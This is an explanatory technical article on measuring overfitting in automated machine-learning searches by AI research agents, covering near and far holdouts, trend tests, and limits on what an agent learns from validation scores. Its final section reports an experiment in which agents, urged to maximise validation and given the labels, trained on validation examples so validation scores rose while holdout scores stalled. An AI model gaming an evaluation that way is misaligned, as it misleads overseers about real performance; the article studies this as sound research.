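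There is some reason to prefer a scale of this kind. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every method has a skill s and every question has a difficulty. Difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d. A method answers correctly when its skill exceeds the question's difficulty plus a random disturbance, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Difficulty and disturbance together have mean m and variance d² + 1, so

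accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(d² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy gives its *probit*, which behaves much like log-odds. If two tests have the same spread of difficulties, their probits differ by a constant that depends only on how much harder one test is than the other. If the far test has a wider spread, the gap grows with skill even on the probit scale, again without overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

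Their CIFAR-10 results fit it surprisingly well. The table lists four of the seven models whose scores appear in their main text and also gives the drops in probits.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop, points | Drop, probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

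From the weakest model to the strongest, the drop shrinks by three quarters in percentage points but hardly changes in probits, staying between 0.42 and 0.47 for all seven models. A fixed difference in difficulty would produce about the same slope near the top of the percentage scale, so the slope of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 isn't much evidence that better models were more robust. On ImageNet, the drop in probits grew slightly, from 0.31 for the early network AlexNet to 0.36 for the most accurate model.

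Recht and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after the change of scale. Years of tuning should have widened the gap most on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for many researchers to have tuned on it heavily, but the gap there is constant in probits. For a new search, the developer should choose the scale before seeing the far scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one on which the gap looks constant.

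### How little it takes to make a test far

In the same study, Recht and colleagues found that small choices in assembling a test set can create a large gap without any search. They built three new versions of the ImageNet test set from one pool of photographs. Paid annotators had judged whether each photograph matched its label, and the versions differed in how much agreement they required. The researchers also reviewed all three by hand and removed mislabelled images.

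Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched the original test set's agreement rates than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a version that required at least 70% agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs with the highest agreement. The models were the same each time, so the choice of photographs accounts for the whole 14-point range.

A developer who writes new questions after the search, following the old instructions as closely as possible, may therefore end up with a mildly far holdout. The gap would then reflect both overfitting and a difference in difficulty. A random split made before the search avoids this.

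### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt test sets were close copies of the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same regularity holds on more distant data. They trained more than 3,000 models and scored each one on unseen examples from its training source (the near score) and on examples from elsewhere (the far score). They then plotted far scores against near scores, with both axes in probits, so the horizontal axis shows the near score, not time or search budget.

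The points usually fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in far scores that the line accounts for, was 0.991 for CIFAR-10 models tested on CINIC-10, a benchmark with the same categories but a different source of images. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs, where the far test used later years and counted only the worst-performing region. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. A search that only tunes settings might therefore show a steady transfer slope, at least for mild changes of domain.

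The slope needn't be 1. Miller and colleagues proved for a simplified problem that it depends on how the change of domain alters the signal-to-noise ratio. Their proof assumes that the model is independent of the direction of the shift. If someone chooses the shift after seeing the models, the scores can stop following the line, and a model whose pretraining data contain information about the shift can score above it.

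Image models trained on neither CIFAR-10 nor its rebuilt version also had a near–far gap, though a smaller one than models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the usual gap comes partly from training on one source and partly from harder images in the far test. In an agent's search, the gap measured before the agent trains the model is a similar baseline, as long as neither test was in the model's pretraining data.

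A known line also gives a fairer standard for judging a new method. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines *effective robustness* as a model's far accuracy minus the far accuracy that the line predicts from its near accuracy. If ordinary recipes that score 60 on the near test usually score 45 on the far test, a recipe that scores 60 and 50 has an effective robustness of 5 points. That recipe can still be a poor choice if it lowered the near score from 76 to 60 and the far score from 55 to 50. The paper therefore adds *relative robustness*, the change in far accuracy that the recipe causes, which is −5 points here. A useful method should be positive on both measures, and few of the models tested were.

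### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a benchmark where models look for tumours in tissue images and the far test comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% near accuracy had far accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On such a test, the near score is a very poor predictor of the far score. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images. R² was only 0.44 with ordinary noise, but 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

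You may be able to tell when near and far accuracy are only weakly correlated without having labels for the far tests. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows much the same near-to-far line as accuracy, and that near and far agreement are weakly correlated where near and far accuracy are.

Near and far scores can also move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined Camelyon17 by retraining only the last layer of ten versions of one image network, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every version, higher near accuracy went with lower far accuracy. When they added models trained to rely on different features from one another, in some plots far accuracy rose with near accuracy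 and then fell, much like the peaked history in the honesty example. They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues attribute harmful specialisation to features that help in one domain and mislead in the other. If cows appear on grass in the near images and on sand in the far ones, and camels the other way round, a model that relies on the background will score better on the near test and worse on the far one. They proved that adding one such feature to a simple linear model can lower its near error while raising its far error.

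They also explain how a study can miss the pattern. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten versions on one plot, near accuracy barely varied and the inverse relation disappeared. A search can hide the pattern in a similar way because it keeps only the methods with the highest development scores. A rejected recipe might have done better on the far tests, but it would not appear on the curve of incumbents. After the search, the developer can score a sample of rejected recipes on the far holdout to check for such a trade-off.

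Wrong labels in the training data can turn a positive relation between near and far accuracy into a negative one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the correct label. With correct labels, near and far accuracy rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, higher near accuracy went with lower far accuracy among models that had memorised every label. The relation stayed positive but weakened among models that stopped training early or had less capacity to memorise. In a separate linear simulation with noisy labels, adding training data raised near accuracy and lowered far accuracy. An agent that generates its own training examples could have the same problem if many of those examples are wrong and its recipes train long enough to memorise them.

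The relation between near and far scores can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared scores on the majority and minority groups within a dataset and found a moon-shaped curve, which bent more when the training data contained a stronger misleading correlation. Teney and colleagues read this result as a negative relation that becomes positive beyond a transition point. If the same happens in a search, an early fall in the far score could reverse later, and a slope estimated from the first few incumbents would predict later scores poorly.

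Even when far accuracy clearly rises with near accuracy overall, there can be a large group of far examples on which models with higher near accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such groups with a program that selects far examples to minimize the correlation between near and far accuracy. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total.

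Because a program that looks for a negative correlation might be expected to find one, Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models that had played no part in selecting them. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlation. The share of the far data affected varied a great deal. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only about 6% of the far data.

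The evidence is less clear for broadly pretrained models, which most agents' recipes start from. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested pretrained models that handle both images and text, without training them further on these tasks. The correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as robustness, because the models' training may have included both the near and the far data, or neither. For an honesty search, a sensible precaution is to divide the far tests into groups beforehand, such as negotiations over price and negotiations over safety, and plot a separate curve for each.

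## How to record the curve and test it for a trend

To draw a curve of far scores, a developer needs saved copies of the methods that the search passed through. The procedure below produces the curve while keeping both holdouts sealed.

1. Fix the holdouts and the analysis before the search starts. Split off the near holdout at random and choose the far tests. Write down the scale for the scores, the unit of the horizontal axis, the number of independent searches, the budget of each and the amount of widening that would matter in practice. The earlier warning about choosing a scale after seeing the far scores applies to all of these choices.

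2. Save every attempt with its code, including the attempts that lost. Shin's agents committed each candidate script to version control before running it, so anyone with the working directory can rerun it. The public archive holds only the logs and the final code, which isn't enough to rescore most of the intermediate scripts. Failed attempts need care too. Shin's log gives crashed scripts a forecast error of 0, which would be a perfect score if an analysis forgot to exclude them.

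3. Let the search run to its planned end. Shin used a control script that counted the rows in the log and started no new session once the count reached the limit. Sessions already under way could overshoot, so the three searches made 232, 228 and 201 attempts on a budget of about 200. This does no harm, because the holdout played no part in when they stopped.

4. Choose which methods to retrain by a rule fixed in advance, such as the incumbents after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 scored methods. Shin's searches kept 42, 61 and 46 improvements, and retraining that many language models would be expensive. Add the untrained model, which gives the starting gap, and a random sample of methods that didn't win, to check for the trade-off that a curve of incumbents can hide.

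5. Retrain each method from source several times with fresh random seeds. The model saved during the search may owe its place to one lucky training run, and retraining measures what the recipe usually produces. Score the retrained models on the development set as well. The average drop from the logged score estimates how much the lucky run contributed.

6. Score all the retrained models once, in one batch, on the near and far holdouts, and keep the result for every question. If a language model grades the answers, use the same version throughout, because a change of grader halfway along the curve could look like a trend.

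7. Run the planned analysis and report every search, including the ones that failed.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues used a variant that takes less compute. Their evaluator scored each candidate on the test data during the search but hid the test scores from the agents and from the program that steered them. This gives a full curve without retraining. However, the scores still depend partly on luck in training, and the test data stays held out only if nobody acts on the logged scores.

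Shin also went back and scored two intermediate methods from each search. The first search gives a three-point curve. The figures are forecast errors divided by the error of a simple average of all forecasters, so lower is better.

| Method in the first search | Search period | Later quarters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.964 | 1.027 | 0.063 |
| Intermediate | 0.924 | 1.004 | 0.080 |
| Final | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.087 |

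The gap widened, but the error on the later quarters fell at each step, so stopping early would have been a mistake. The curve is coarse because Shin picked the intermediate methods to represent different phases of the search rather than by a rule fixed in advance.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

The same scores can look different against different measures of progress.

| Horizontal axis | Good for showing | Poor for showing |
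|---|---|---|
| Iteration | The order of events in one search | How many methods got a score |
| Scored methods | How many chances luck has had | What the search cost |
| Hours | What a longer wait buys | Differences between searches on different hardware |
| Compute | What more spending buys | How many chances luck has had |
| Development score | How much of each gain reaches the holdout | When the gain came, or how long the search stalled |
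| Leaderboard rank | Whether the leading methods also lead elsewhere | The size of the differences, or the order of discovery |

The number of iterations in a search can differ from the number of methods it scores. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research agents 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. A step was one run of the validation command, and many runs crashed, timed out or broke a rule of the task. On average, 100 steps gave the agent AIDE 89 valid results and The AI Scientist v2 only 73. Selection inflation depends on the number of valid scores, so the number of scored methods is usually a better axis than the number of iterations for studying the effect of luck.

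Two versions of a system can compare quite differently at equal hours than at equal compute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on eight graphics processors and on one. After 24 hours, the eight-processor version led by 15.0 percentile points on the test data (71.8 to 56.8), but it had used eight times as much compute. When each version had used 24 processor-hours, the lead was only 3.1 points.

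The development score is the natural axis for measuring transfer, and it is close to the one Recht and colleagues used for image models. But it hides stalls, because a search whose last hundred attempts make no progress adds no new point. A time axis shows these stalls. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), a study of automated model tuning, plots validation and test regret (the distance from the best achievable result) over 200 iterations. On one of its two benchmarks, both curves stopped improving at the same time. The paper attributes this to a limited set of settings to search, since overfitting would have let the validation curve improve alone.

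The method ranked first on the development set could have come from any point in the search, so a slope in far scores across the methods ranked first to tenth is not evidence of a trend over time. The top method's development score is also the most inflated by selection, so a disappointing far score is partly to be expected. Methods at neighbouring ranks can be a tenth of a point apart or ten points apart.

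### Signed and absolute gaps

The vertical axis needs a choice too, and Zou and colleagues define two versions of it. They first convert each score to an improvement over the starting code, divided by the range between the best and worst possible scores. Then

signed gap = validation improvement − test improvement

absolute gap = |validation improvement − test improvement|

A positive signed gap means that the method improved more on the validation data than on the test data, which is what overfitting and selection inflation produce. A negative gap means that the improvement was larger on the test data. Zou and colleagues read a negative gap as a sign that the test split is harder, but their formula implies the opposite.

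They compare agents by the absolute version. Each of the six agents did every task three times with the same language model, GPT-5.4, for a total of 324 runs. In each run, the framework took the code with the best validation result and scored it once on the test data.

| Agent | Mean test improvement | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
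| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The absolute gaps in the table don't establish that OpenEvolve overfits most, because an absolute gap can't distinguish overfitting from noise. Two runs with signed gaps of +0.04 and −0.04 average to 0, while their absolute gaps average to 0.04. If the signed gaps were only normal noise around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the mean absolute gap would still be about 0.03, which is typical of the table.

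Larger gains also allow larger gaps. On the nine tasks where the agents found gains most easily, Autoresearch improved the test score by 0.349, with an absolute gap of 0.044, about an eighth of the gain. On the other nine, it improved the score by 0.035, with a gap of 0.023, about two thirds of the gain. The raw gap was smaller on the second group, even though a much smaller share of the progress there may have been real.

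The formula also hides some harm. Zou and colleagues set any result below the baseline to 0, so a method that gains 0.05 on validation and loses 0.10 on the test gets a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.15. The developer should keep the negative values for a far holdout, because a recipe can make the model worse there than it was before training.

Across the 324 runs, the rank correlation between the absolute gap and test improvement was 0.10 (p = 0.08). On the nine harder tasks it was −0.18 (p = 0.02), so runs with larger gaps tended to do slightly worse. This evidence is weak because the study tested twelve measures on each group of tasks and runs on the same task are related. The experiment has validation curves for all 100 steps but only one test result per run, so it can't show whether the gap grew during the search.

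### Testing for a trend

With several checkpoints per search, the developer can fit a straight line to the gap within each one:

gap = a + b × log₂(scored methods) + error

The slope b is the number of points the gap gains each time the budget doubles. A logarithm suits most searches because their progress slows. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted test performance using the logarithms of running time and the number of parallel workers, and their formula accounted for 98% of the variation.

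The developer should fit separate lines to the two parts of the whole gap, the development–near gap and the near–far gap, because luck alone gives the first a positive slope. In the earlier example with 200 questions, selection inflation rises from 5.0 points after ten methods to 8.6 after 150, so luck is enough to explain a slope of about 0.9 points per doubling of the number of methods. A line fitted to the far score is also useful, since a gap can widen while the far score is still rising.

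Successive incumbents in one search are not independent. The incumbent after 80 attempts is often an edit of the one after 40, so it inherits any lucky or misleading idea in the earlier recipe. Fifteen checkpoints from one search therefore contain much less information about searches in general than one checkpoint from each of fifteen searches. An ordinary regression on all the checkpoints would treat them as independent, so its confidence interval would be too narrow.

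Shin's results show how much whole searches can differ, even with the same agent, instructions and data. Of the three searches, the first and third ended with similar errors on the search period, at 0.858 and 0.808 times the error of the simple average. On the later quarters, the first was still better than the average, at 0.945, but the third was worse, at 1.089. Someone who ran only one of these searches would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on chance.

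The remedy is to resample whole searches. The developer draws searches at random with replacement, keeps all the checkpoints of each search drawn, calculates the average slope, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. With very few searches, this interval is too narrow because few different samples are possible (only ten with three searches). It is then safer to calculate one slope per search and use the usual t interval for their mean.

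Suppose five honesty searches give slopes for the near–far gap of 0.2, 1.8, −0.5, 1.1 and 0.4 points per doubling. The mean is 0.6, and the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 1.7. The number of scored methods doubles four times between 10 and 160, so the estimated widening is 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 6.8.

A straight-line fit can miss a turning point. In the peaked history described at the beginning, the gap went from 30 to 5 and back to 30. If the midway incumbent sits in the middle of the logarithmic axis, the fitted slope is 0. The developer should therefore plot the far scores and also test for a fall from their peak.

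That second test can also mislead, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose 15 checkpoints are equally good, and any two of them get different results on 15% of 500 far questions. The highest score will still exceed the average by about 2 points, so even a flat curve will seem to have fallen from a peak. One solution is to split the far questions randomly into halves, find the peak on one half, and measure the fall on the other.

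### How precise the curve can be

Suppose the far holdout has 500 yes-or-no questions and two checkpoints both score near 60%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points. If the checkpoints answered different questions, the standard error of their difference would be 2.2 × √2, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval would then be about ±6 points, so a true decline of 5 points would usually go undetected.

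Pairing narrows this a great deal. If both checkpoints answer the same 500 questions, the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. When the two accuracies are close,

standard error of the difference ≈ √(share of questions with different results / number of questions)

If the checkpoints differ on 15% of the 500 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.15/500), or 1.7 points, and the interval shrinks to ±3.4 points. An unpaired test would need about 1,600 questions per checkpoint to be as precise. The procedure saves the result for each question as well as the totals because the paired test needs them.

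Pairing removes question luck but not training luck. Suppose that retraining the same recipe changes its accuracy by a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Comparison on 500 far questions | Standard error, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed models, different questions | 3.1 | ±6.1 |
| Two fixed models, same questions | 1.7 | ±3.4 |
| Two recipes, same questions, one training run each | 3.3 | ±6.5 |
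| Two recipes, same questions, five training runs each | 2.1 | ±4.2 |

The last row is slightly pessimistic, because averaging over training runs also removes some of the question noise. A paired interval from a single pair of models applies only to those two models, not to the recipes that produced them, even though it looks precise.

The change in a gap is noisier than the change in a score because it depends on two holdouts. If each holdout has 500 questions and two fixed models get different results on 15% of them, the interval for the change in the near–far gap from one model to the other is ±4.8 points when results are paired by question and ±8.6 points when they are not.

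The remaining uncertainty comes from searches taking different paths, and running more searches reduces it. If the slopes vary as much as they did in the five honesty searches, the 95% interval for the widening over four doublings depends on the number of searches as follows.

| Independent searches | 95% interval for the widening, points |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.7 |
| 5 | ±4.4 |
| 10 | ±2.5 |
| 20 | ±1.6 |

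The interval is half as wide with five searches as with three. Five searches with five checkpoints each and three training runs per checkpoint require 75 training runs, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more searches and more points on each curve. Adding searches is usually better for testing a trend.

Adding questions does not help when the far holdout has only one unit of the kind that matters. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to find ways of estimating an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw its average error on six models, and a seventh model served as the far holdout. Over 34 candidate methods, all scored on the seventh model, the average error on the six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00.

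Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the search overfitted the six models, which is very plausible because the error on them was almost zero. But the flat far curve describes only one held-out model in one search. An eighth model might have shown a clear improvement or decline, and only more held-out models could show how typical the seventh is. Time series have a similar limit. Shin's best method cut the forecast error by 19% on the later quarters, but the p-value was 0.127 because there were only 36 quarters and the errors in neighbouring quarters are related.

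### "No significant widening" is not "constant"

The five honesty searches gave an interval from −2.0 to 6.8 points. It includes 0, so the developer can report no significant widening, but it also includes a widening of 6 points, which could matter a lot to someone deciding how long to search. A study with three searches and 100 far questions would almost always find no significant widening, whether or not the gap widened.

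To call the gap constant, the developer needs to rule out every change large enough to matter. Suppose the plan set the smallest such change at 3 points. The whole interval must then lie between −3 and +3. With ten searches and an interval of ±2.5, the estimate would have to be within half a point of zero. With five searches, the interval is ±4.4, too wide to fit within those limits whatever the estimate. From those five searches, the developer could accurately report that the gap probably grew by a few points or stayed about the same, and that a widening of more than 7 points is unlikely.

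### How monitoring uses up a holdout

These calculations all assume that the far scores did not influence the search. A developer who watches the curve as it forms can break this assumption without changing the agent, either by stopping the search because of the curve or by letting it continue because the far scores still look good. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the ways analysts reuse a holdout adaptively.

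Stopping at the peak of the far curve, or picking the checkpoint with the highest far score afterwards, turns the far holdout into a validation set. Selection then inflates the chosen score, by about 2 points in the example with 15 equally good checkpoints. To report how well the chosen recipe works, the developer needs another test that nobody has used. Chen and colleagues, who chose a method by its held-out score, kept a behavioural audit for this purpose.

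The comparison with the best possible choice has the same bias. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculated how well their system would have done if it had picked each final entry by its test score. It would have done about 4 percentile points better at 24 hours and slightly less than 4 points better at 72. Part of that difference is luck in the test scores, so the real loss from choosing without them was probably smaller. The calculation came after the search and changed nothing, so it did not break the seal.

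Dividing the far tests in advance allows some monitoring, with one part used for stopping and selection and the other sealed until the end. However, with 250 questions in each part, the unpaired interval for two checkpoints widens from ±6 points to almost ±9. If possible, the sealed part should come from a different dataset, because a recipe chosen on one kind of negotiation may suit that kind better than others.

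Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult one holdout many times. The analyst can access the holdout only through their algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares each submitted model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout average with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. Each reply reveals little about the holdout, so the analyst can't easily fit a model to it. For large samples, the analyst can safely make a very large number of queries as long as most of them show no overfitting.

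Thresholdout doesn't transfer well to far holdouts. It assumes that the training and holdout data come from the same source, so it treats a large difference between their scores as a sign of overfitting. A far score differs from the development score before the search begins, and if that difference exceeds the threshold, nearly every query would be flagged and the query budget would run out. The developer could instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the far score has reached 50. SparseValidate, a second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, handles such questions and limits how much the whole series of answers can reveal about the holdout.

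The size of the holdout is the other obstacle. Bertran and colleagues tested a one-bit scheme in which agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The scheme guarantees a margin of error for every improvement, given here for up to 50 queries and seven improvements. The first row below gives their figures for 5,000 examples, and the other rows apply the same formula to smaller holdouts.

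| Questions in the holdout | Margin at the first improvement, points | Margin at the seventh, points |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 | ±4.7 |
| 500 | ±7.5 | ±14.9 |
| 200 | ±11.9 | ±23.5 |

Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter version of the formula, which can halve the margin when accuracy is high but helps only slightly when it is near 60%. Both versions give worst-case guarantees, and the gaps the researchers observed were much smaller, at most 1.9 points. Still, a developer with 200 negotiations can't use the guarantee to tell a real gain of 10 points from none. The guarantee also covers only new questions from the same far source, so it would not show whether a recipe had come to suit only negotiations.

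Information from the far holdout can also leak between searches. If poor results on negotiations lead the developer to change the instructions for a second search, the developer needs a new far holdout for the second curve.

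## When agents keep generalising and when they overfit

In the worst case, an agent that learns from its own scores can overfit a development set quickly. Whether real agents do so depends heavily on what they can see and what they are told to do. The most direct evidence comes from Bertran and colleagues, who ran the same kind of agent under ordinary conditions and under conditions that encouraged it to exploit the validation data. In both cases, they measured performance on a near holdout at every improvement.

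### People on Kaggle

Results from human competitors had already given some reason to doubt the worst case. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner and is in effect a sealed near holdout. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

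In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the line fitted to private accuracy against public accuracy lay close to the diagonal. If contestants had overfitted the public part, later submissions would have gained public accuracy without gaining private accuracy. The organisers of the exception confirmed that its two parts were not a simple random split. The busiest competition had about 35,000 submissions.

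Closer inspection showed signs of mild overfitting. In the four largest competitions scored on accuracy, gaps too big to be chance were rarest among each team's first submissions and most common among the top 10%. But the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point. Large gaps mostly came from competitions with very little test data. One had only 90 examples in the public part of its test set, and another had 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. They also suspect that changes in the data source are now a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets.

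### Agents under ordinary conditions

Bertran and colleagues gave agents built on a Claude Opus model eight tasks, including predicting incomes from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. On each task, the agent edited a training script, trained a model and received the model's validation score, for up to several hundred iterations. Its instructions were neutral: try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. The validation examples stayed outside its workspace. For most tasks, the validation set and the holdout were random halves of the standard evaluation set. For the language-modelling task, they were separate stretches of one text collection.

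The validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks. *AIRA_2* reports a similar result for Kaggle tasks once a separate program does the scoring. The searches produced only 41 improvements, between four and eight per task, so each curve has few points. These points are enough to rule out a large divergence but not a small one late in the search.

Large validation sets also helped. Most had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. With 5,000 examples and an accuracy of 94%, the best of 150 equally good models would score only about 0.9 points above its true accuracy, compared with 8.6 points in the earlier example with 200 questions. On a small honesty benchmark, the two curves would probably not stay as close, even if the agent behaved the same way.

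### Why a short recipe can't carry much

Bertran and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting to how short the recipes are. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final recipe is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. Information about the validation examples can reach new models only through that list, which is too short to hold much detail about thousands of individual examples.

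The mathematical version starts with a set M of possible descriptions, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and a fixed way of turning each description into a trained model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these models satisfies

|validation error − true error| ≤ √(ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n))

where

- |M| is the number of possible descriptions
- n is the number of validation examples
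- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The validation error is the average loss on the n validation examples, and the true error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. The loss on each example must lie between 0 and 1.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the two errors differ by more than ε to 2exp(−2nε²) for one model chosen without looking at the validation data. The chance that this happens to at least one of |M| models is at most |M| times as large. Setting 2|M|exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. Because the bound covers all the models at once, it holds even if the agent sees their scores and then chooses among them in any way.

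The table gives the margin for δ = 0.05. The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Possible descriptions | Margin with 5,000 examples, points | Margin with 200 examples, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.9 | ±9.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.3 | ±16.3 |
| 1 million | ±4.2 | ±20.9 |
| Every prompt of up to 32 tokens | ±19.6 | ±97.9 |

With 5,000 examples, going from a thousand descriptions to a million adds less than a point to the margin. The margin in the last row is too wide to be useful, mainly because the calculation counts every string of 32 tokens, including gibberish. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number of tokens as a practical measure of length. They leave open how to construct a tighter bound, which would give more weight to the messages that a language model is likely to write.

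With that vocabulary, a 32-token prompt can hold at most about 530 bits, too few to memorise the labels of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which take about 16,600. But the answer key for a development set of 200 yes-or-no questions takes only 200 bits, so a short prompt is much weaker evidence against memorisation when the development set is small.

The bound also doesn't apply to a distant holdout, because the true error is defined on new examples from the same source. For example, the shortcut of always giving the customer bad news is a very short recipe, but it would fail in a negotiation where the truth is welcome.

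Bertran and colleagues explain the lack of overfitting by description length, but two other explanations could also be true. They cite earlier work showing that models in an ordinary project often make very similar predictions, so the best score depends less on luck. They also cite work showing that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers.

### Rebuilding a method from 32 tokens

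Bertran and colleagues tested their account by checking whether the recipes fit into short descriptions. After each improvement, one agent read the search log and the best training script, then wrote a prompt of at most 32 tokens. Other agents checked drafts for missing or ambiguous details. A fresh agent then received only the final prompt, the training data and some starter code. It couldn't see the validation data, the original script or the log, and it had instructions not to tune any settings.

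A rebuilt model counted as a match if the original's validation score was no more than 5% better in relative terms. Of the 41 rebuilt models, 38 matched, two failed on ImageNet and one failed on CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues attribute the failures to details that the short prompts left out, although prompts of 64 tokens gave the same number of failures on the same two datasets.

The 5% allowance is generous on some tasks. Fresh agents given a blank prompt produced models that averaged 91.1% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and 79.2% on predicting incomes. The final models in a related experiment with the same tasks scored 94.3% and 81.9%, so a blank prompt would have been enough for a match. The eight matches on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the prompts conveyed the recipe. The matches on a synthetic gene-expression task are much stronger evidence,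 because blank prompts gave 61.8% there, compared with a final score of 74.9%.

A test of one language-modelling recipe, which had about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, is more convincing. The researchers shortened the recipe's description in steps from 64 tokens to 4 and had five fresh agents rebuild the model from each version. Surprisingly, the rebuilt models did as well as the original with descriptions as short as 16 tokens. They did much worse at 8 tokens, when the description no longer included the batch size and some details of the network.

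This evidence depends on the prompt being the fresh agent's only source of validation information, but a language model might have memorised some of the public validation data during training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, since the searches improved gradually and very short prompts worked badly. They accept that only newer datasets would settle the question. The formal guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model, so the original could still depend on the validation data in some other way.

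### Learning only "improved" or "not improved"

A developer can also limit what the agent learns during the search, as Bertran and colleagues did with the one-bit scheme described earlier. The scheme adapts a leaderboard method from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), which releases a rounded score. This approach works because a search only needs to keep track of the best model, which is easier than scoring every model accurately. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n² adaptive queries in general, where n is the number of holdout examples.

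The one-bit replies limit the number of paths the search can take. Suppose the agent may submit 50 models and the search stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six must fall among the remaining 49. This allows about 14 million possible records of the search up to the seventh improvement, or less than 24 bits. Using this number as |M| in the bound, and dividing δ equally among the seven improvements, gives the margin of ±4.7 points for 5,000 examples mentioned earlier.

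The exact scores seem to have added little, since the agents did as well without them. Many useful choices probably made a large enough difference that a yes or no was enough. On the five classification tasks, the tighter version of the bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points fell within them. The margins were narrow enough to show that the best models were better than some of the earlier ones on new examples from the same source.

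### Agents with the validation data in hand

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They now told the agents that validation performance was the sole objective and that past agents had achieved very strong results. They also let the agents read the validation examples and labels. On five of the eight tasks, they also shrank the validation set. For CIFAR-10 they cut it from 5,000 images to 200, and they corrupted 10% of the training and validation labels to reward memorisation.

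The agents soon found that the easiest way to raise the validation score was to train on the validation examples. Some added them to the training data, while others fine-tuned a trained model on them. Early in a run, the validation and holdout scores usually moved together. Once the agent started using the validation examples, the validation score kept improving while the holdout score stalled or got worse. At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms (for example, 90% accuracy compared with 80%).

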